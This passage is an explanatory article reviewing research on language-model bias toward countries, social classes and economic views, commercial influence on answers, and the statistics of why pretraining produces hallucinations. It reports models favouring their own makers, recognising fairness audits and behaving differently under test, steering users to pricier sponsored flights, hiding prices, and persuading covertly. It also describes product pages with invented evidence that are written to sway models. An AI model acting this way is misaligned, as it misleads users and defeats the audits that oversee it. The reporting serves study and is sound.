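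The reported effect size for instruction tuning is 0.086, which is negligible by the paper's own threshold of 0.2. The same two averages also appear elsewhere in the paper as a measure of differences between languages, so one of the two reports may be a mistake. It seems clear, though, that the same countries came out ahead with or without the tuning.

Prompts in Russian or Chinese produced less than half as much bias as prompts in English, but did not reverse it. Chinese names scored slightly worse in Chinese (−0.054) than in English (0.021). Elbouanani and colleagues suspect that English text shapes the models' associations in every language. Some of the difference could come from the translations, which they made with software and had native speakers check.

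In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found that geopolitical bias arose in post-training, not pretraining. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of one model from each of seven developers, making them choose between countries in 28 pairings. Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's own country or region. The French model Mistral became pro-French only when the prompt was in French.

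The two results may be compatible. A general preference for rich Western countries could come from the web text that all the models share, and post-training could add a preference for the developer's home country. This would also fit DeepSeek's weaker tilt toward the US on most brands. This explanation is a guess, because neither paper measured both biases on the same models.

### When a prior overrides the evidence

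Elbouanani and colleagues call the effect of a name a form of "prior-driven hallucination", because the model relies on learned associations instead of the information in its prompt. Suppose a sentence describes North Korea inviting outside inspectors and publishing its accounts, and the model labels this "Not Credible". The answer is biased, since the model would have accepted the same evidence about Sweden. It is also a hallucination in the sense of being unfaithful to the source.

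A shift in probability only produces a false answer if it changes which label the model picks. To see how often that happens, the researchers calculated F1 scores, a measure of labelling accuracy from 0 to 1. Most countries scored close to the average. North Korea scored 0.10 below it overall and 0.16 below it on the credibility task, and countries in the poorest quarter by GDP also had significantly lower scores. Accuracy tended to be lower for names with strong bias, whether favourable or unfavourable. Replacing all names with "X" made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The false labels therefore appear to be concentrated on a minority of names, and hiding the name is a simple precaution when it shouldn't affect the decision.

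Models can also lack information about poor countries. Kerche and colleagues cite the WorldBench project, which found that language models give less accurate facts about countries with weaker economies. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) suggests that a model asked about a thinly documented country may invent a figure and state it confidently, offer a vague description or refuse to answer.

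Other kinds of bias involve no false statements. Zook said in a University of Kentucky press release about *The silicon gaze* that the project was less concerned with hallucinations than with places that models consistently overlook.

### Could the prior be accurate?

Some of what these tests count as bias might be knowledge. Most people would trust a Swedish government announcement more than a North Korean one, with good reason, and TEPCO, the Japanese power company with one of the lowest scores in the name-swapping test, ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) studied geography because many facts about places can be checked. It found that models could predict a good deal about real places, but also that they rated people in richer areas as more likeable, attractive and intelligent.

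If a sentence determines the label, even an accurate prior should make no difference. But some of the sentences may not determine it. One describes weeks of blocked aid deliveries and mass displacement in areas governed by X, and the model has to rate the humanitarian urgency as low, moderate, high or critical. Reasonable readers could disagree about whether it is "high" or "critical", and knowing the country would help them decide.

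The models' average F1 score was 0.868 on the credibility task, which has two labels, but only 0.451 on the humanitarian task and 0.375 on a task about regulatory violations with six labels. The lower scores could partly reflect weak models or ambiguous sentences. The gap between the richest and poorest countries was also widest on the humanitarian task, so part of it is probably ordinary inference from incomplete evidence. The divide between rich and poor countries on the credibility task is harder to explain this way, because it was still stark even though the models usually got the label right.

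The test gives every country the same correct label for a given sentence, so even true knowledge about a country can only lower a model's accuracy. The lower accuracy for North Korea therefore doesn't prove that the model's prior about the country is wrong. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world, and say that the scores are not judgements of the countries themselves.

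A prior that is accurate on average can still be unfair in a single case. A well-run company in a country with many frauds deserves to be assessed on its own accounts, but a lender's model may mark it down for its address. For a question such as where people smell worse, it is hard to see what fact the prior could reflect.

### Rich and poor people

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for social class bias. They wrote 40 questions that each require a choice between people from two classes. One question is whether an upper-class or a working-class person should get a job dealing with clients, based on first impressions of their clothing. They used each question for all six pairings of four classes, which made 240 prompts. Two annotators judged each answer as biased or unbiased.

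The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (a single answer) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral Small. By topic, the share was 25% for lifestyle questions, 2.3% for education and 0.3% for crime. Anthropic's models scored best largely because they refused to choose in more than 80% of cases. Refusing is sensible when a question contains no relevant information, but it is little evidence of how the same model would rank real applicants.

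The paper also says that bias was strongest between distant classes, but its numbers don't support this. The highest rate was 18.9%, for the upper class against the upper-middle class, compared with 10.6% for the upper class against the working class.

Models do not always favour the rich. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) had leading models choose between equally qualified candidates from different classes, with no neutral option. The models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. In parallel tests on gender, the same models favoured women when forced to make a hiring choice, but followed traditional stereotypes when they wrote freely. Eight of the ten tests the researchers compared detected gender bias, but the tests' rankings of the most biased models matched no better than chance. A company that uses a single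 test to pick the fairest model is therefore choosing more or less at random.

The stakes are highest in hiring, lending and medicine. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, reports that 38% of lenders used AI in 2024 and most of them relied on outside products for tasks such as underwriting and risk scoring. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran applied the name-swapping method to job applications, credit files and emergency patients. They put the same profiles under 40 names signalling different races and genders, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

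None of the study's 36 planned comparisons showed a difference that survived correction for multiple testing. Black applicants received slightly higher hiring ratings, by 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Being listed first improved a person's position by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect about as large as any effect of race or gender, or larger. These results are encouraging, but the names were chosen to signal race and gender, not wealth, and the study could not rule out small penalties in lending and medical rankings. It covered ratings, rankings and yes-or-no decisions but not pay advice, for which the researchers cite earlier work that did find penalties.

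The models could also detect that they were being tested. When all four candidates had identical profiles, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked the purpose of the request, called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The researchers got a ranking only by hiding the comparison among candidates of varying quality. Audits with obvious pairs, including many tests of class bias, may therefore measure how a model behaves in an audit.

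Medical results are less reassuring, though they come from older models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with word-association tests adapted from psychology. The average bias score for socioeconomic status was 0.56, where zero means no bias. Models with stronger associations were more likely to make discriminatory choices in medical scenarios, and having models reason step by step did not significantly reduce the bias.

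### Free text and newer models

Elbouanani and colleagues tested only classification, and warn against applying their results to open-ended writing. The evidence on open-ended writing is more limited, but suggests a similar pattern. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites research in which models asked for travel tips named fewer places and gave less detail for countries with a lower GDP. In a small, exploratory study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had four chatbots answer questions about "development" and write stories about people with different names. They describe the results as Western-centred and patterned by race and gender.

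Advice can also change with the apparent status of the person asking. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a model's answers to users with high-status profiles were about half a standard deviation more positive in tone, and another model rated them as more helpful. These users got more assertive advice that drew on networks and contacts, while users with low-status profiles got warmer but more generic language, with more hedging. The test involved no forced choice or ranking, and a user who saw only one answer could not notice the difference.

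The tests on countries and firms also need repeating on newer models. The 16 models in the name-swapping test were released between December 2023 and April 2025, and the test excluded GPT and Gemini because of cost. *Location Not Found* (2026) covers 32 models, both open and proprietary, and finds a tilt towards the United States in almost all of them. The tilt ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4 on the paper's measure. Within each language, answers also favoured large or Western countries over smaller ones. Answers in Spanish, for example, over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras and Bolivia.

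## Bias in economic judgement and from commercial interests

A model that rates Sweden as more trustworthy than Algeria on identical evidence is plainly biased. Bias is harder to establish when a model usually favours minimum wages, because economists disagree about their effects and the evidence may support that answer. Counting the model's opinions can't distinguish bias from a correct reading of the research. Testing for bias requires questions on which the two sides of the debate predict different results and for which somebody has measured the actual result.

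### Errors that lean one way

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, built such a test from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a treatment, an outcome and the sign of the effect, which can be positive, negative, absent or mixed. To identify contested findings, they asked four language models which sign supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect, without showing the models the published result. A finding counted as contested if the models' majority answers for the two camps differed. For example, supporters of free markets would expect a minimum wage increase to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment not to fall.

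This produced 1,056 contested findings. The published result matched the interventionist view in 507 of them and the market view in 371, or 878 in total. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications, and each accepted more than 93% of them.

The researchers then gave 20 models the background of each study and had them predict the sign:

| | Correct when the result fits the intervention view | Correct when it fits the market view | Gap |
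|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 points |
| 7 open-weight models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 points |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist results. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better on the market ones. The average gap was 20 points in healthcare but one point in trade. The gap hardly shrank when the researchers compared only findings of similar difficulty. In two Qwen models the gap already existed after pretraining, and it widened with instruction tuning, in one of them from 9.9 to 20.3 points.

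If the evidence mostly favoured intervention, a model that followed it would often give interventionist answers, and counting its opinions would make it look biased. But it would still identify market-friendly results where they occur. A model that misses these results more often than interventionist ones is less reliable in one direction, whatever the balance of the evidence.

However, a model can show such a gap without exaggerating how often either side is right. Suppose it reliably gets half of the 878 answers right and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 57.7% of the time to match the share of results that support intervention. It would be right on about 79% of the interventionist findings and 71% of the market ones, a gap of nearly eight points. The real models came close to that 57.7% rate, favoring intervention in 59.5% of the predictions that matched one of the two views.

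The direction of the errors is a stricter measure of bias, because the guesser in this example makes as many errors towards the market as towards intervention. Among the proprietary models, errors towards intervention outnumbered errors towards the market by 2.3 per 100 errors. Among the open-weight models, the excess was 7.3. The models therefore do seem to lean towards intervention, but much less than the gap in accuracy suggests. Lee and colleagues also point out that journals may publish a skewed selection of effects, and that the newest models tend towards the market side. The cause hardly matters to a user with a single question, since most of these models are more likely to give a wrong answer when the market view is right.

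### Sharing money and taking risks

Economists also study preferences by watching what people choose in simple games. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, did this with open-weight models. In their version of the dictator game, a player offers somebody else a share of a pot of money. If the other person refuses, the player keeps everything, so a selfish player offers nothing. Most models offered close to half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

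The researchers fitted the offers to a standard formula for dislike of inequality:

value(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the player keeps. α measures how much the player minds having more than the other person, and β how much the player minds having less. Up to an even split, giving away one more percentage point of the pot costs the player one point and narrows the gap between the shares by two. The player therefore prefers to give whenever α is above 0.5. The estimates for the more generous models convert to α values between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with a human average of about 0.42.

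I put more weight on α being above 0.5 than on its exact size, because stronger aversions with more random noise predict the same offers.

 

However, the comparison with people doesn't depend on the formula. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models also gave away more in the dictator game than human players did.

This generosity depends heavily on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 advised a player to offer about 1% of the pot, but offered about 44% when it played that role itself. Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount and gets the full price if the buyer refuses. The best choice is still to offer nothing, and the models moved towards it, with offers from the Llama 4 models falling to zero. Giving the models a persona, such as a secretary from Dallas, made little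 difference except in Gemma 3.

The researchers think disguising the game changed the models' behaviour because the original version leads models to draw on the academic literature on fairness, which some cited in their explanations. That seems likely, but people would probably also share a windfall more readily than they would give a discount to an institutional buyer. The change in behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that the models' preferences are less stable than people's.

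In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, six of which tested preferences. In one, the player receives $1,000, then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In a separate scenario, the player receives $2,000, then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both choices are between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

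On the preference questions, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. The other ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a model accounts for base rates when it estimates a probability. Larger and newer models answered these more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

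Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback in training makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs, but they did not test either explanation. The questions are famous, so a large model's training data may include both the puzzles and their solutions. All 12 models in the study are now old.

This is compatible with the Federal Reserve paper, in which models were fairer than people, because the preference questions were about risk and time, not sharing. A model can resemble people in one respect and not in the other. The rational beliefs are also compatible with the skewed predictions about economic policy, because a model can calculate the answer to a probability puzzle but not whether a particular health reform worked. In both papers, instructions about character had limited effect. For example, telling a model to act as a rational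 investor reduced its biases only modestly.

### A budget for Spain and Germany

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in 12 areas, six times per model and country. All four allocated far less to pensions than European governments do, although a lean towards intervention and equality might suggest generous pensions. They allocated far more to housing and employment. The size of these differences varied widely between models. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% of the budget to pensions and GPT-4o 7.9%.

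The researchers conclude that the bias doesn't fit on a scale from left to right. They think the models reproduce public debate, in which the housing crisis gets more attention than pensions. That may be part of it, but the form they had to fill in offers a simpler explanation. It had only five lines for pensions and seven for housing. The last column of this table shows what each area would get if a model gave every line the same amount:

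| Area | Typical European share | Average of the models | Equal amount per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 10% |

In all four areas, the models' average is closer to an equal division than to the real budgets. The form also included education, justice and the environment, which the European reference figures don't list separately, so the models had less left for pensions. The prompt also described each country's problems and asked for an allocation rather than a forecast of the actual budget. A government that relied on such an answer would still get a strange budget, but the experiment is weak evidence of a political preference.

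### Advice that favours AI

These leanings can exist even if nobody profits from them. Commercial interest can affect answers through the developer's training and product choices, through paid placement, or through outsiders who write web pages for models to find. Developers have a clear motive because models are expensive to run and advertising could help pay for them, but a motive is not evidence that commercial interest has changed the answers.

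Models that favour AI in their advice would benefit every company that sells it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 17 models 100 questions about what to study, where to work, which startup to found and what to invest in, requesting the five best options each time. The questions did not mention AI, but the four proprietary models included it in 88% of their lists and the open-weight models in 75%. When the proprietary models listed AI, they usually put it first. It appeared in 99% of their lists of things to study and 70% of their lists of investments.

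These percentages don't show that the models recommend AI too often, because nobody knows how often it belongs on such a list. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty.

Their salary test is more convincing because it has a reference. They took 2,000 job titles from US work-visa records and had the models estimate the pay. They compared AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, place and industry, and calculated the error as a percentage of the real salary:

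AI premium = average error for AI jobs − average error for other jobs

Proprietary models typically overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 10.3 percentage points more than salaries for comparable jobs outside AI. For open-weight models, the difference was 4.2 points. A proprietary model that overestimated an ordinary salary by 5% would therefore typically overestimate the salary of a comparable AI job by about 15%. The salary records date from fiscal year 2024 and the models answered more than a year later, so fast growth in AI pay could explain some of the difference.

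The cause may be unrelated to sales. In the open-weight models' internal representations, the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" was closer than the names of other fields to general phrases about academic disciplines, even negative ones such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". This suggests that AI comes up readily in any such context, not that the models rate it highly. Trabelsi and colleagues also suggest that human raters may have rewarded answers that mention AI. The experiments covered AI as a field and do not establish that models promote AI products.

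### Models and their makers

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides more direct evidence that some models protect the companies that built them. The preregistered study collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 different prompts to have 21 of those companies' models discuss the stories. It tested whether a company's models treated its own controversies more favourably than other companies' controversies, relative to how other models treated the same controversies.

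Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, but there was no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete praise for the maker and complete condemnation of everybody else. In one of the more extreme examples, DeepSeek's model dismissed an accusation that the company had improperly harvested OpenAI's data as a competitor's unsubstantiated claim. A reader who saw only that answer might find it reasonable, so it takes thousands of answers to detect the bias.

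The companies' public promises do not predict these results well. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by selective emphasis. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should not privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help. Finke and Casper found no comparable statement about conflicts of interest from Google or Alibaba, whose models showed no detectable favouritism.

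Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained this loyalty in on purpose. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that it could arise without deliberate training. When told they were a different company's model, models came to prefer that company. This happened even with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented maker, Ramp AI, which no developer had a reason to promote. A general tendency to favour whatever is associated with oneself could therefore produce some of the loyalty, but it doesn't explain why models from three of the seven companies showed none.

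### Paid placement

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that companies once described advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Several are now experimenting with sponsored content. In the controlled studies so far, researchers wrote the instructions, so the results show what a model will do for a sponsor but not what any company has told its model to do.

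Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, suggested, but did not require, that models acting as travel assistants favour airlines that paid a commission. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $699, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases. In other scenarios, GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with a sponsored alternative 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in 24% of unfavourable comparisons. The models' behaviour also varied with the user's apparent social status.

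Users can counter this themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-source and two OpenAI models and got similar results. It then tested short requests that an ordinary user could add to a prompt. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI ones, but users have to suspect a problem before they think to add it.

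Salvi and colleagues measured how promotion affects people's choices. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
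|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A book's position made little difference, but the chatbot's arguments nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page. Labels did not significantly reduce this effect. A promise to label advertisements therefore protects users much less than a promise to keep sponsors out of the instructions that shape the answer.

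The harm to these readers was small, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the rest. Participants were also about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, whichever system they had used. The same persuasion would cost users much more if it led them to book a flight at twice the price.

Ordinary quality tests would probably not reveal such instructions. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment, found that telling a chatbot to insert advertisements lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

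### Pages written for models to find

A company can also influence a chatbot's answers by changing what the model reads about the company's products, without paying the chatbot's operator. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. Models already prefer well-known brands, and this practice can reverse that preference.

In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), products whose descriptions appealed to authority, for example by citing made-up clinical evidence, reliably beat the established brand in direct comparisons. Such language had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 points in a product's rating, and it costs nothing to write. When several brands could use it, those that didn't received no recommendations once their competitors did. Each brand therefore has a reason to use it, even if all of them would be better off if none did.

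These experiments used supplied text, so they don't show how many real recommendations already depend on such pages. But they show that a model can give commercially biased answers whether or not its developer is honest. If a model repeats an invented clinical trial from a product page, its answer is faithful to the source but false, and skewed towards whoever wrote the page.

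## Why next-word training produces false statements

Models can repeat falsehoods from a source, such as an invented clinical trial on a product page, but they also state falsehoods that come from no source. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

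False statements in the training text cause some errors. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would produce false statements even if every training text were true. (Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.) Their argument starts from the idea that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid from invalid ones.

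### Using a text generator as a classifier

A large but finite set of plausible texts can be divided into valid texts and errors. For a question about somebody's birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, and the other 364 dates are errors.

A language model gives every text a probability, so it can also classify texts as valid or invalid. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote only errors, all equally often.

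The classifier is tested on a mixture of texts. Half come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are all valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The misclassification rate is the share it labels wrongly. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

The central theorem connects this rate to the errors the model makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, meaning the total probability it gives to errors.
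- err_iiv is the misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of the training distribution consists of those same texts.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. In the mixture, the errors share half of the total probability equally, so each has a probability of 1/(2|E|). An accepted error therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

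Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the mixture. If δ is zero, texts below the threshold also make up 30% of what the model writes. Very little of this can be valid, at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors. If δ isn't zero, the 30% can be off by up to δ. Adding up both kinds of classifier mistake gives the theorem.

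The bound can be tight. Suppose a model must name the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, can't abstain, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. The true date is the only one it misclassifies, and its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then puts the error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.73%.

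### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound only requires a model to make errors if δ is small. For example, suppose a model answers every question with "I don't know", while its training text gives a date 90% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. All of the model's output is above the threshold, but that answer makes up only 10% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.9. This is large enough that the bound no longer requires any errors, which is consistent with the model making none. When a model can't learn certain facts, it therefore has to either make errors on them or depart from the frequencies in its training text.

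Pretraining discourages such a departure. It minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training text, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 40% of the training distribution but only 30% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would then reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment has magnitude δ. If a model can make the adjustment but would no longer reduce its loss by doing so, its δ must be near zero.

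Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, the pretrained GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well, though reinforcement learning made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this result concerns choosing between given options, while their theory needs calibration in freely written text.

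The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. A model that has already written "For Italian food, try La" has to continue with some name, but next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole texts, including one without errors. Writing token by token may still cause mistakes in practice, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation at each step, but the theorem describes a different, statistical cause.

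### Facts that appear only once

The theorem gives a number only when the misclassification rate is known. Kalai and colleagues work out that rate for arbitrary facts, where no pattern links the question to the answer. A person's birthday is an arbitrary fact because a model can't infer it from their name, whereas it can learn spelling rules from other words.

For such facts, the important quantity is how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was missing from its training text. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this kind of quantity. Suppose a list records 100 restaurant visits, and 20 of the restaurants appear only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next visit will be to a restaurant that isn't on the list. If one of the 100 visits is crossed out at random, the chance that its restaurant appears nowhere else on the list is exactly 20%, and the next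 visit is in almost the same position as the one crossed out.

On questions with no answer in the training text, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. Training couldn't have depended on which answer was right, so one may as well imagine drawing the right answers at random after training is over. The misclassification rate on these questions is therefore about one half, the theorem doubles it, and every such question counts in full. This gives a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

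err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the training set. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, since both the right answer and an abstention are valid. The term with N allows for random variation in the training sample.

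The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model whose error rate comes close to this minimum. The model memorises every answer it has seen. On all other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99% probability.

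Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formulas give something slightly weaker, and how much weaker depends on the number of examples. For 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, they work out as follows:

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs on at least | The best known construction errs on at most |
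|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

"About 20%" is a fair summary for a very large training set, but "at least 20%" slightly overstates the theorem, and the guarantee is much weaker with a million examples. The percentages are of answers rather than people, so a celebrity's birthday, which comes up more often, counts for more than a stranger's.

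The model in the last column also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. It abstains as often as human writers do, but their abstentions reflect gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's.

By contrast, every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and so is the lower bound on the error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong, although a lower bound of zero is compatible with any error rate.

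Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound, without prompts or abstentions. One of their examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. If half of all such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would make up about half of its own such statements. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily help, because in many large collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates, which can leave only one copy of a fact that appeared twice.

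### Errors from a poor model

Models also make mistakes about things that follow a rule or appear often. Kalai and colleagues put many of these down to a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the pattern or hasn't fitted it well. If a multiple-choice question has C options and exactly one right answer, the error rate is at least

2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve.

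"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases it sees only "out of", so its error rate across the two sentences is at least 50%, no matter how much text it trains on.

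Counting letters causes similar trouble for newer models. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. These models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, the data can't explain the difference in their answers.

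Invented references are harder to explain, because few references should be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training text. Authors want people to find their work, so a typical paper is listed on their web pages, in their CVs, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Yet made-up references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it doesn't contradict a lower bound on errors, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. Kalai and Vempala also suggested that a network may run out of capacity, and took this as a reason to let models consult a database of facts, even one that contains nothing beyond the training text.

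That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less informative. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate predicts how often a calibrated model will go wrong. "Poor model" is more a label for errors already observed, at least until there is a way to measure how poor a large model is at storing references. The paper also briefly covers other causes. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, are too hard for any computer. Some questions look familiar but aren't, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, and some training text is wrong.

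### Testing the once-seen bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then used it to generate another 10,000. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it matched no real film.

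As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A share of 20% would therefore correspond to a hallucination rate of around 10%, half of what the simple rule gives, so the once-seen share alone is a poor predictor of the hallucination rate. This doesn't refute the theory, because the models also became less calibrated as the share rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide and don't check it strictly.

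They also fine-tuned four older models, two T5 models and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when a smaller share of the facts appeared only once in the training data. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models remember facts better if they see them more often. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because it lowered the share of facts seen only once by repeating facts.

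The theory also predicts that making a model less calibrated can reduce its hallucinations. To test this, Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about those facts. In some of the bigram models, extra weight on about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut the rate by about 40%. Late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, where only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so its smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how they would respond. The theory doesn't explain why the timing should matter.

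Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained ten times as often on some facts may bring them up too often. The method would then reduce hallucination by making the model more biased.

Kalai and colleagues cite these results as largely confirming their theory. Kalai and Vempala were also the two reviewers of the published paper. That doesn't make the results wrong, but tests on larger models by people less involved in the theory would be more convincing.

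### Errors on facts that the model knows
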